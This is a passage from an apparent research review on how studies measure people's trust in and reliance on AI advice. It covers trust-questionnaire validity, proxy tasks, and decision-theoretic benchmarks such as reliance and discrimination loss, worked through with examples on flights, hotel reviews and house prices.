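| Single question | "How much do you trust this system?" | The participant takes "trust" to mean "like" |
| Scale with several items | Agreement with a dozen statements about the system, averaged | Some statements concern something else, such as speed |
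| Ratings of capability, benevolence and integrity | "The system is competent", "The system is honest" | The participant thinks well of the system but wouldn't depend on it |
| Stated willingness to use | "I would use this system at work" | The system saves effort |
| Behaviour | Switching to the AI's answer | The participant wants to finish quickly |

Ratings of capability, benevolence and integrity come from research on trust between people, and it isn't clear that all three make sense for a machine. In the 2026 study *The persuasive power of large language models*, participants rated an AI on 11 statements. Their ratings of benevolence and integrity had an estimated correlation of 0.966, so the researchers merged the two into one score.

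Researchers must also specify whom or what the participant is rating. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) concerns a human academic adviser who works with an AI. Participants rated the adviser's expertise, integrity and benevolence, and those who saw the AI also rated their trust in the adviser, the AI and the pair as a team separately. A single question about trust in the advice would have combined trust in all three.

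### Whether a trust scale measures trust

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. Researchers can test it by checking whether the items on a scale vary together as the theory predicts, whether scores correlate with measures of related concepts, and whether scores change when the system becomes less trustworthy.

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) ran these tests on the trust questionnaire most commonly used in this field, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for use with automation. Each of the 1,485 participants watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system worked well and the other failed. The faulty car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the faulty chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

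The questionnaire has seven statements about trust and five about distrust. Jian and co-workers considered trust and distrust opposites, so many researchers reverse the scores on the five distrust statements and average all twelve. Scharowski and colleagues found that the answers didn't fit this single score. On a common index of fit, where 0.95 or more counts as good, the single-score model reached 0.887 and a model with separate scores for trust and distrust reached 0.952. The trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.70, which is strong but well short of the −1 expected of exact opposites.

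The scoring method can change what a study reports. Suppose a participant answers 6 out of 7 on all seven trust items and all five distrust items, because the AI seems both impressive and dangerous. Reverse-scoring turns the five distrust answers into 2s, so the average is 4.3, close to that of someone who has no strong feelings and answers 4 throughout. The average would hide the difference between these two people, who might use the AI's advice quite differently.

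The evidence for scoring trust and distrust separately isn't conclusive. On another index, even the two-score version came out at 0.103, when Scharowski and colleagues had set a target of below 0.06. The trust items are worded positively and the distrust items negatively, so part of the split could come from how people respond to negative wording. Participants watched videos and made no decisions with the AI, so the study tests the questionnaire's structure and its sensitivity to obvious failures, but not its ability to predict reliance.

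Researchers often change a scale to suit their experiment. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used an eight-item trust scale and reversed the meaning of three items, for example by changing "very predictable" to "very unpredictable". Reversing items is a common way to counter people's tendency to agree with whatever they read. But if trust and distrust are partly separate, disagreeing with a negative statement may not be the same as agreeing with a positive one, and the new scale may measure something slightly different. The paper includes both wordings, so readers can judge for themselves.

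Many researchers don't publish the wording of their questionnaires. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) surveyed 83 papers, of which 32 used questionnaires with several items. Those 32 papers used 21 different questionnaires. In 19 cases the researchers had modified an existing questionnaire, and in 8 of those they didn't report what they had changed. Vereschak and colleagues found none in which researchers had validated their changes. In the neighbouring field of human-robot interaction, the review *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) found custom questions in 26.5% of studies and validated tools in 20.6%.

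An unpublished scale prevents proper replication. If a second team tests the same AI and finds lower trust, the cause could be the participants, the procedure or the questions, and nobody can rule out the questions without seeing them. Readers also can't tell whether an item was leading, or whether a "trust" score came mostly from statements about convenience. Writing new questions is sometimes unavoidable, but publishing them takes little effort. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that McGrath and co-workers have validated both the 12-item questionnaire and a three-item version for current AI applications, so researchers who are short of time now have less reason to write their own.

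### What an experiment on trust needs

A good questionnaire can still fail to measure trust if the experiment gives participants no reason to trust or distrust anything. Vereschak and colleagues identify three elements in theories of trust: it is an attitude, it involves positive expectations, and it arises only when someone is vulnerable to a bad outcome. In their example, a seriously ill patient is vulnerable because the treatment a doctor proposes may fail or cause severe side effects. The patient trusts the doctor's suggestion if they expect the treatment to work and accept that risk, but they may also take it without trust, expecting little, because they have no alternative. If the illness were minor and the treatment harmless, Vereschak and colleagues would call the patient's attitude confidence rather than trust.

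Only 22 of the 83 papers defined trust, and they used 11 definitions between them. All 11 treated trust as an attitude and eight included positive expectations, but only three mentioned vulnerability. Twelve of the experiments involved no vulnerability. Of the 65 quantitative studies, 20 used real consequences, such as losing money or having to wait after a wrong decision, while 48 used imaginary ones, such as a simulated car accident. Participants may not feel endangered by a simulation. In one simulated emergency evacuation, they rated its credibility at 1.5 out of 7.

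Researchers can create positive expectations by telling participants how accurate the AI is, or by making its first few recommendations correct. Vereschak and colleagues suggest that a study is more likely to become one of distrust if its AI is less than about 60% to 70% accurate, although the threshold would be higher in medicine.

By this standard, an online worker who earns a flat fee for judging loan applications and rates the AI 6 out of 7 has expressed confidence, not trust. This is partly a matter of definition, and the rating may still be useful for comparing two versions of the system. The distinction matters mainly when researchers generalize from the rating to people with more at stake.

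The survey also uses its own terms inconsistently. In one passage, Vereschak and colleagues define reliance as following a recommendation and compliance as asking for one, but they swap the two terms when they list behavioural measures. Their "overreliance" therefore means requesting advice when it costs too much, which isn't comparable with over-reliance in the usual sense.

### Predicting the AI instead of making the decision

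A proxy task replaces the decision with something researchers can test more easily. The most common proxy task is forward simulation, in which participants see a case, often with an explanation, and predict the AI's answer. In counterfactual simulation, they predict how a change to the case, such as a higher income, would affect the AI's answer.

Simulation tasks, in which participants predict an AI's output, test understanding better than asking people whether they understand. Researchers can also always check the predictions by running the model. But a participant could correctly predict that an AI will reject every self-employed loan applicant without knowing which of those applicants would repay. Simulation tasks also force people to study the AI, which they may not do when their job is to make a decision.

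Buçinca and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of task lead to the same conclusions. They showed online workers 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The AI was right 75% of the time. It gave two kinds of explanation, and each participant who saw explanations got one kind for 12 meals and the other for the remaining 12:

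- The inductive explanation showed four other meals that the AI considered similar, leaving participants to draw their own conclusion.
- The deductive explanation listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. It could reveal an error, such as mistaking beets for bacon.

In the proxy experiment, 183 participants were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In the other experiment, 102 different participants made the decision themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations.

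| | Proxy task: example meals | Proxy task: ingredient list | Actual decision: example meals | Actual decision: ingredient list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | – | – | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

Participants in the proxy task trusted and preferred the AI that showed example meals, while those making actual decisions trusted and preferred the one that listed ingredients. A designer who ran only the proxy experiment would therefore have chosen example meals, the version that people making actual decisions liked less. But when the AI was wrong, people were right 63% of the time with example meals and 48% with ingredient lists. Ratings from the actual task would thus have led the designer to choose the version that was worse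 for catching errors, and accuracy in the proxy task would have shown no difference between the two.

Buçinca and colleagues explain the reversal by mental effort. Participants in the proxy task had to study the explanations and found the ingredient lists more demanding, so they preferred the example meals. People making decisions could avoid that effort by accepting the recommendation. This is plausible, but they couldn't confirm it because they measured mental demand only in the proxy task.

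The researchers also ran the actual decision task in person with 11 people, mostly graduate students, who described their thoughts aloud. Eight preferred the example meals, as participants in the proxy task had. The researchers suspect that talking made participants examine the explanations, much as cognitive forcing does. If so, thinking aloud, a standard method for studying decisions, can change how people make them. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just 11 participants and their background differed from that of the other participants.

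The main result also has limits. The differences in trust were small, at 0.15 and 0.24 points on a five-point scale, and each person saw only about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation. The two groups differed in more than their task, because the researchers recruited them separately and paid them different amounts. However, both experiments gave the same main results when repeated. Ratings and performance also sometimes agreed. People who saw explanations trusted the AI more than those who saw only its recommendations (3.56 against 3.17) and made more correct decisions (74% against 68%). The experiments show that proxy tasks and ratings can mislead, but they don't measure how often.

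A simulation test is a reasonable choice when people's actual work involves predicting what the AI will do. For example, an engineer checking a lending model before release needs to know how it will treat unusual applicants. For a loan officer, the same test measures an ability that may or may not improve her decisions.

### Whether people who report trust rely on the AI

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed research on automation and found that the average correlation across people between stated trust and reliance was "quite low". This suggests that a short trust questionnaire, though easier than measuring reliance, is not a good substitute for it.

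Studies from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found a correlation of 0.425 between trust scores and following the AI's recommendation, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much people followed it. But it also reports negative correlations within groups, including −0.35 among participants who saw no explanation. This can happen if the groups that trusted the AI more also followed it more for some other reason, such as the kind of explanation they saw. In that case, the overall correlation is poor evidence that a more trusting person follows the AI more.

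*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlation and regression results, so it almost certainly uses the same data, but it labels the questionnaire scores "subjective reliance" instead of trust. A reader who took the two works for separate studies would count one result twice and might think it applied to two different concepts.

People can also follow an AI that they rate badly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that ratings mostly matched reliance, but participants who received feedback followed an unhelpful assistant's advice on 61% of the final trials despite rating its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Without feedback, participants' reliance didn't reflect the quality of the assistants at all, although their ratings still did to some extent. Measuring only behaviour would not have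 shown that participants had noticed something wrong.

Interviews suggest one reason for such gaps. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than the AI, which they said invented facts and was weak at mathematics, but they still relied on the AI more. Social barriers discouraged them from asking the experts. In this study, reliance means choosing whom to consult rather than accepting a particular recommendation.

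The timing of the question may also matter. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that a general tendency to trust, measured as a personality trait, did not predict reliance in earlier studies. It proposes asking about trust after each decision and testing whether the answer predicts switching to the AI's advice on the next one. The rating then comes before the behaviour, whereas a rating at the end of a session may be a result of what happened, since a participant who followed the AI and did well has a reason to report trust. Among the 55 studies with questionnaires that Vereschak and colleagues examined, 22 used them only at the end and 13 used them after every trial.

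Even if trust correlated perfectly with following advice, that would not show whether people relied on the AI appropriately. This also limits what researchers can conclude when explanations change trust ratings. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI was and how much people trusted it. Whether that added trust is desirable depends on how often the AI is right and whether people notice when it is wrong.

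### Questions that only participants can answer

Ratings are still useful for studying attitudes, which are hard to infer from behaviour. An employee who follows an AI's shift schedule may think it unfair but have no power to refuse, so researchers can't tell from her compliance whether she thinks it is fair. Two loan officers may be equally accurate even though one finds the work exhausting. Buçinca and colleagues themselves argue that ratings should complement measures of performance rather than replace them.

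Questionnaires can also cover periods and habits that a laboratory session leaves out. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes a scale by Hou and co-workers that separates reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use of generative AI, and another scale that measures dependency, including how preoccupied people are with the AI. Both scales still rely on self-reports, but a researcher could hardly observe such preoccupation in 24 decisions about meals.

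People's experience of a system also affects whether they keep using it. Participants in an experiment have to use the AI until the end, while employees can often ignore it. Suppose one tool raises accuracy by 10 percentage points when people use it, but they find it so tiresome that they use it on only 40% of cases. Its overall gain is 4 points. A more pleasant tool that adds 6 points and is used on 90% of cases has an overall gain of 5.4 points. An experiment that scored only decisions would rank the first tool higher.

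This argument helps a designer choose only if ratings predict continued use, and the evidence often covers only stated intentions. The three-item trust scale by McGrath and co-workers predicted people's intention to rely on a system, which was also measured by questionnaire. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) included a three-item measure of willingness to use AI assistants in future, but its main finding was that neither AI nor human advice changed what people did when they had an incentive. Researchers would have to follow the same people for weeks or months after the experiment to learn whether early ratings predict later use.

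## Decision theory: when a study can say that people decided badly

Researchers who run experiments on AI advice often conclude that participants relied on the AI too much or too little. They usually judge this by comparing decisions with the ground truth, so a participant who followed wrong advice counts as having over-relied. But participants can't see the ground truth when they decide, and a sensible person will sometimes follow advice that turns out to be wrong. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers can call decisions flawed only if the participants had enough information to work out the best ones. They take their standard from statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty.

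### The five parts of a decision problem

Hullman and colleagues explain their definition with an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book a flight. A decision problem has five parts:

- The uncertain state is the fact that determines which decision is better. Here it is whether the flight will be delayed.
- The signal is the information the participant sees, such as the route, the time, the airline's recent delays and the AI's prediction.
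- The data-generating model gives the probability of every combination of signal and state. It contains both how often flights are late overall and how often flights with a particular signal are late.
- The action is the participant's response, which here is to book or not to book.
- The scoring rule gives a score for each combination of action and state.

In one version of the experiment, the scoring rule is as follows.

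| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Don't book | −$0.50 | +$0.80 |

In decision theory, a rational participant works out the probability of a delay from the signal and then picks the action with the highest expected score. If *q* is the probability of a delay, booking earns 0.5(1 − *q*) − *q* on average, and not booking earns −0.5(1 − *q*) + 0.8*q*. Booking is better only when *q* is below about 36%. At 40%, booking loses 10 cents on average and not booking gains 2 cents, so the participant should not book, even though the flight will probably be on time.

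Six out of ten such flights leave on time, and a participant who turns down all ten loses 50 cents on each of those six. A researcher who judged each decision by its outcome would record six errors, although the participant made the best available choice every time. Someone who booked all ten would look right more often but earn less. Hullman and colleagues therefore compare each decision with the one that has the highest expected score given the signal. The scoring rule still depends on outcomes, and better decisions earn more over many trials, but one outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was good.

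### What participants need to know

To get from the signal to a probability, the participant needs to know something about the data-generating model. By Bayes' rule,

Pr(state | signal) = Pr(signal and state) / Pr(signal)

In another version of the flight experiment, participants start with $10 and lose 50 cents whenever they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one. The researchers tell them that the AI is 80% accurate, but not how often flights are late. Suppose that the AI is equally accurate on late and punctual flights, and that it predicts a delay. The best response depends on the missing number:

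| | If 10% of flights are late | If 50% of flights are late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings per 100 flights | 8 | 40 |
| False warnings per 100 flights | 18 | 10 |
| Chance that a warning is right | 31% | 80% |
| Best response to a warning | Book | Don't book |

A participant who believes that delays are rare will sensibly ignore an AI's warning that a flight will be late. If half the flights in the dataset were late, the researchers would record this as under-reliance, but the participant only lacked the delay rate, which the researchers knew.

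A confidence score could give participants the probability directly, provided they know what it refers to. Among all flights with a displayed confidence of 80%, the AI may be right less often when it predicts a delay than when it predicts an on-time flight. Hullman and colleagues recommend that the score apply to the particular prediction on screen, and that researchers tell participants so. Researchers can also show participants a sample of past flights with the AI's predictions and the outcomes. Outcome feedback during the experiment can also teach the probabilities, but it takes many trials because people learn little from each one.

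Once participants have the necessary information, a low score has a limited number of explanations, which Hullman and colleagues call sources of loss:

- Prior loss comes from a wrong belief about how common delays are.
- Receiver loss comes from misreading the signal, for instance a confusing chart.
- Updating loss comes from reading the signal correctly but drawing the wrong probability from it.
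- Optimization loss comes from choosing the wrong action for the probability, such as booking at 40% under the scoring rule in the first table.

A clearer chart might reduce receiver loss but would not help people who book at 40%. Participants may also have misunderstood the task, which can look like any of these losses. Hullman and colleagues offer no general method for measuring each source separately, so for now the list is more useful for planning an experiment than for analysing one.

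### Paying and evaluating people by the same rule

Participants learn what to aim for from the scoring rule. If researchers pay people by the rule in the first table and then evaluate them on plain accuracy, they reward caution and then count it as error. Bansal and colleagues' experiment had a milder form of this problem, because they paid bonuses for passing accuracy thresholds but analysed average accuracy. A participant judging beer reviews who would have missed a bonus by copying the AI had reason to overrule it on a few doubtful reviews, even at the risk of a lower score. Participants paid a flat fee have no scoring rule, so each has to guess whether the researchers want speed, accuracy or something else.

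When participants report a probability instead of an action, researchers can use a proper scoring rule, which pays people the most, on average, for reporting what they believe. Suppose a participant thinks a delay is 70% likely. Under the Brier measure, 1 − (report − outcome)², an honest report of 70% earns 0.79 on average and an exaggerated report of 100% earns 0.70. If the rule instead uses the plain distance, 1 − |report − outcome|, the honest report earns 0.58 and the exaggerated one 0.70. Participants paid by the plain distance therefore have a reason to report extreme probabilities, which a researcher could mistake for overconfidence.

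Proper scoring rules also allow an exception to the advice about using the same rule twice. If people have reported their true beliefs, researchers can work out which decision those beliefs imply under other payoffs. For example, a participant who reported a 40% chance of delay should not book under the rule in the first table. Probabilities also carry more information than yes-or-no answers because they distinguish someone who is 51% sure from someone who is 99% sure.

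### How often published studies meet the standard

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 of the studies from Lai and colleagues' survey, all published between 2018 and 2021. Seven dealt only with perceptions or tastes, such as reactions to music recommendations, so there was no best decision to identify. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, for instance that participants over-relied on the AI.

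| Did participants have enough information to find the best decision? | Studies |
|---|---|
| In every condition | 7 |
| In some conditions only | 3 |
| No | 25 |
| Unclear from the paper | 4 |

Of the 39 studies, 10 (26%) gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Three of those 10 did so in only some conditions, and the researchers didn't allow for this difference in information when they compared the conditions.

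Some sources give different figures because the paper changed between drafts. Jessica Hullman's 2024 blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* quotes an early draft in which 6 of 35 studies (17%) met the standard. A later preprint, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024), has the same counts as the published version.

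Only 7 of the 39 studies used the same scoring rule to pay participants and to analyse their answers, while 25 used different ones. Fourteen paid a flat fee in all their experiments, although the paper's counts for this question add up to 38 instead of 39. Even researchers who gave enough information rarely compared participants' scores with the best attainable score, and often implied that people could have reached 100%. Others told participants the AI's accuracy on test data, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different.

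The 26% figure needs some caution. Two of the researchers split the papers between them and discussed only the difficult ones, so each classification usually rests on one researcher's judgment. The sample also ends in 2021, and practice may have changed since. The audit also doesn't show that participants in the other studies decided well. Many of them probably did accept advice carelessly, but those experiments can't separate carelessness from a lack of information.

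### Measuring reliance against a rational decision-maker

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same theory to reliance. It starts from an apparent contradiction. In many experiments, people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rejected too much of its advice. Yet the researchers often attribute most of the loss to over-reliance, meaning that people accepted wrong advice.

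Guo and colleagues treat each case as a choice between the person's own answer and the AI's. When the two are the same, there is nothing to choose, so they define reliance only for disagreements:

reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

This is the switching rate from two-stage experiments. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which uses conventional measures, excludes initial agreements for the same reason. Guo and colleagues instead compare the rate with an appropriate reliance level, which is the rate at which a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and knows the probabilities, would choose the AI's answer. A person over-relies if their rate is above this level and under-relies if it is below. These decision-theoretic definitions do not depend on whether the AI turned out to be right in a particular case.

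The 100 hotel reviews from the two-stage example show the difference. The participant was right on 60 at first and the AI on 80, and they disagreed on 40. Suppose 28 of those 40 were short and 12 were long, and the AI was right on 26 of the short reviews and 4 of the long ones. Since exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, the participant's first answer was right on 2 of the short reviews and 8 of the long ones.

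| Quantity | Meaning | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline, R₀ | The better of always using the AI's answers and always using the person's | 80 |
| Rational benchmark, R | The best expected score from choosing between the two answers case by case | 84 |
| Mis-reliant rational benchmark, Rᵐ | The best expected score at the participant's actual reliance level | 81.4 |
| Behavioural performance, B | The participant's actual score | 77 |

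The benchmark of 84 comes from following the AI on short reviews and the person on long ones. This gives 26 + 8 right answers among the disagreements, plus the 50 reviews on which both were right from the start. It means following the AI in 28 of the 40 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 70%. The participant followed the AI in 25, or 62.5%.

The best way to follow the AI only 25 times is to follow it on 25 of the 28 short reviews. The rational decision-maker can't tell the short reviews apart, so the AI has a 26/28 chance of being right on each. The expected number of right answers is about 23.2 from following the AI, 0.2 from the participant's own answers on the other three short reviews, and 8 on the long ones. Adding the original 50 gives a total of about 81.4.

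Guo and colleagues divide the participant's shortfall into two losses. They measure both in units of the possible gain, Δ = R − R₀, which is 4 points here:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ = (84 − 81.4) / 4 ≈ 0.64

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ = (81.4 − 77) / 4 ≈ 1.11

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it on the wrong cases. They add up to 1.75, which is more than 1 because the participant finished below the baseline. The totals imply that the participant rejected the AI on at least five short reviews and followed it on at least two long ones.

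By the decision-theoretic definition, this participant under-relied on the AI. Yet the usual over-reliance rate, calculated over the AI's 20 wrong recommendations, is 70%. That rate includes ten cases in which the participant had already given the same wrong answer, which Guo and colleagues exclude. It also covers only recommendations that turned out to be wrong, which nobody could have identified in advance. Even the rational decision-maker, who scores 84, has a rate of 60% (12 out of 20), because they make the same ten initial errors and follow the AI on two short reviews where it is wrong.

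A reliance level near the ideal is no guarantee of good decisions, as a comparison with other strategies shows.

| Strategy | Reliance level | Expected score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI on short reviews only | 70% | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| The participant | 62.5% | 77 | 0.64 | 1.11 |
| Always follow the AI | 100% | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| Follow the AI in 28 disagreements chosen at random | 70% | 74 | 0 | 2.5 |

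Someone who picks at random has the appropriate reliance level but the lowest score. Someone who always follows the AI over-relies by the decision-theoretic definition but still scores higher than the participant. Guo and colleagues measure losses in points rather than as a distance from the ideal level because departing from that level doesn't always lower the score much. For example, if both the person and the AI were guessing, every reliance level would lead to an equally bad score.

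### What changed when Guo and colleagues re-analysed three experiments

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published datasets. In two of them, participants had given no first answers, so the team modelled the missing answers as draws from the distribution of human answers to the same case. A participant's estimated reliance in those two datasets therefore depends partly on other people's answers.

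The first dataset was Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was far more accurate than unaided people. Participants did worse than the rational baseline in every condition that Guo and colleagues analysed, and the rational benchmark was only slightly above that baseline. People's own answers added little information to the AI's, so no interface could have produced much synergy. Researchers could have calculated this before the experiment from existing human and AI answers.

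Participants who saw the AI's accuracy had a similar reliance loss to those who saw a heatmap (highlighting of the words that influenced the AI's answer), but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI was more likely to be right than they were. It's unclear how, because the figure was the same for every review and couldn't by itself identify the AI's mistakes. It may have prompted people to keep their own answer only when they felt sure of it.

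The results for Bansal and colleagues' law-school questions are more useful to a designer. Guo and colleagues confirmed the synergy in that experiment but found that participants achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Participants followed the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would, so they over-relied by the decision-theoretic definition too, but the resulting loss was very small. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss, so telling people to trust the AI less would hardly have helped. They needed help to recognise which of its answers were wrong, and the explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

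The remaining dataset came from an experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, in which participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. The one-stage group saw the AI's prediction at once, while the two-stage group answered first. Each participant gave both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that the baselines and benchmarks differed slightly between the groups, so equal scores did not mean equally good use of the advice. The two-stage group had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. In their appendix, Guo and colleagues repeat the analysis with a different estimate of the benchmark and state that all the conclusions held, but they seem to describe the opposite result for reliance loss. The effect of answering first is therefore uncertain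 in these data.

People also did better when they gave probabilities than when they answered yes or no, with both scored on the same scale. AI advice improved their probabilities but made little difference to the quality of their yes-or-no answers. A study that asked only for yes-or-no answers would have missed this benefit.

### Benchmarks that are too high

To calculate a benchmark, researchers have to estimate how often the AI and the person are right for each kind of signal. With few trials, chance differences between the two can make the benchmark too high. Suppose the AI and the person are each right in half of their disagreements about a certain kind of review, so no strategy can do better than 50%. If the dataset contains only four such disagreements, one side will often be right in three or four of them by luck. A researcher who assumes that a rational decision-maker would have followed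 the side that was right more often in those four will calculate a benchmark of about 69% on average.

The problem is worst when every case is unique, as with texts and images, because the rational decision-maker then appears to know each answer in hindsight. In the example with 100 reviews, the benchmark rises from 84 to 90 and the possible gain rises from 4 points to 10. The participant then seems to have missed 13 points instead of 7. If the difference between short and long reviews was instead an accident of this sample, the true benchmark is 80, so there is nothing to gain over the AI alone and the formulas for the losses divide by zero.

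Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating an upper and a lower limit. For the upper limit, they treat the data as the true probabilities. For the lower limit, they group similar signals into clusters and check that the result also holds on data they didn't use to form the clusters. Their main results use the upper limit, which exaggerates the room for improvement, but they report that the lower limit supports the same conclusions.

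*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) refines the clustering by choosing the grouping that scores best on held-out data, as long as its score on the original data isn't much higher. This makes the benchmarks more believable, but a coarse grouping can leave out details that an expert would notice.

### Objections to the approach

Some researchers leave out base rates or payoffs on purpose, because people at work seldom have them. A traveller doesn't know what share of flights will be late, and no one gives a loan officer a table of payoffs. Hullman replies in her blog post that leaving this information out doesn't recreate the real situation, because people have different goals in an experiment than in their own lives. Each participant also fills the gaps differently, so the researchers can't tell poor reasoning from a different understanding of the task.

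This is a good answer to researchers who want to call decisions biased. It helps less with predicting behaviour at work, where people may form an idea of an AI's reliability over months of use. People may go wrong when learning the probabilities, and an experiment that states them removes the need to learn them.

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers who expect participants, especially experts, to supply the probabilities from their own knowledge are also testing whether participants' beliefs happen to match the dataset. In Lai and Tan's experiment, half of the hotel reviews were fake. A participant who assumed that most reviews are honest might have been right about travel websites and still done badly. Hullman and colleagues suggest recording people's own answers and treating the decision as a choice between those and the AI's, as Guo and colleagues do. This makes participants'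 knowledge part of the decision problem, so researchers don't have to assume that participants have none.

Many researchers only want to know which of two interfaces works better. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomized experiment can establish this without a fully specified decision problem. If people with the AI are more accurate than people without it, the AI probably caused the difference. But the researchers can't conclude that the people without it decided badly. For example, the experiments on cognitive forcing can show that procedures such as a 30-second wait made people copy wrong advice less often, whether or not copying it was reasonable. Rankings can still mislead if one interface contains more information than the other, because a rational person would then do better with it however it looked.

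A well-specified problem can also be useless for the research question. Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment on displays of election forecasts, in which participants choose whether to vote and earn 25 cents if their candidate wins. The researchers simulate the election without counting the participant's vote, so voting doesn't affect anyone's pay. If voting had a cost, the best response would clearly be never to vote, but the experiment would then measure how many people had misunderstood the game.

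Some critics doubt that people should be held to the standard of a rational decision-maker, since no one calculates perfectly. Hullman and colleagues reply that the standard is a reference point, not a prediction of how people behave. Researchers may prefer a different standard, but they should justify it just as carefully.

Effort is a harder problem, because the scoring rule includes the participant's pay but not the time spent checking. In the hotel example, a participant who used both answers perfectly would get four more reviews right out of 100 than the AI alone, which is worth 20 cents at five cents each. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe reliance as a trade-off between effort and reward, which suggests that many people would sensibly copy the AI, even though the formulas would give them a reliance loss of 1. Hullman and colleagues recommend calculating the value of the signals before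 the experiment to see whether participants have any reason to study them.

In the framework of Guo and colleagues, the decision-maker can choose only between the person's answer and the AI's. When the answers are numbers, people can also choose a value in between. If a snack has 50 calories, the person says 40 and the AI says 60, the average is exactly right while both answers are off by 10. The framework's upper limit on performance is then too low. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions don't yet cover such tasks. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that accept-or-reject measures come from studies of AIs that predict a single label. A long answer from a language model may contain both good and bad advice.

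### From counting errors to valuing information

Later work in this line asks what information each party has that the other lacks. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the complementary value of a signal V, given a person's decisions D, as

complementary value = R(D and V) − R(D)

where R is the best expected score that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. If V is the AI's prediction, a high value means that the prediction contains something useful that people's decisions don't yet reflect. An accurate AI can have a low value if it is right about the same cases as the person. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the value of an AI's signal alone, which ordinary benchmarks measure, and its value in combination with what the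 person knows.

The 2025 paper tested the idea with 421 online participants, who estimated the prices of 12 houses and then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers had disguised two of the six facts about each house to make them hard for people to use. One AI used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data to keep the two AIs' average errors almost equal, at 14.3% and 14.5%.

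The AI with access to the disguised facts reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points, and the other by 5.96. The difference is small, and the ranges of plausible values overlap. A new kind of explanation had a clearer effect. It added highlights to an ordinary SHAP explanation, marking the facts from which the AI drew information that people tended to miss. With the AI that used all six facts, errors fell by 6.94 points with the highlights, 5.88 with SHAP alone and 5.96 with no explanation.

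The researchers had built the missing information into the task, so the experiment shows that the method can work when there is missing information to find. They also paid participants by squared error but analysed percentage error, a kind of mismatch that Hullman and Hartline, who co-wrote both papers, advise against.

The same paper re-analysed judgments by 5,524 people about whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total information value available, people's own decisions about 15%, and their decisions with AI advice about 30%. Even after seeing the AI's predictions, people made decisions that contained less than half as much information value as the predictions themselves. An accuracy score would have shown that the advice helped, but not how much of its information went unused.

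In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues use the theory to prove that an explanation calculated from the case and the AI's prediction adds nothing for a rational decision-maker who already has both. SHAP scores, for example, only rearrange information that such a person could extract unaided. Anyone who expects such an explanation to help is therefore assuming that people miss some of that information, and should be able to say which. The paper recommends first estimating the possible gain, then the part that people's decisions don't already capture, and only then running an experiment to measure how much of that remaining part the explanation delivers.

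In a demonstration with chest X-rays, the best use of the patient information improved the expected score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score achievable without that information. The explanations alone offered much less of this improvement, so a doctor would still have had to study the X-ray.

These calculations need a scoring rule, but in medicine or law people may disagree about how much worse one error is than another. Both 2025 papers propose repeating the comparison over all proper scoring rules. If one AI offers more information under every rule, researchers can recommend it without deciding how to weigh the errors. If the ranking changes with the rule, a hospital choosing between AIs has to decide for itself how harmful a missed disease is compared with an unnecessary biopsy.

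## Experiments with professionals and in working institutions

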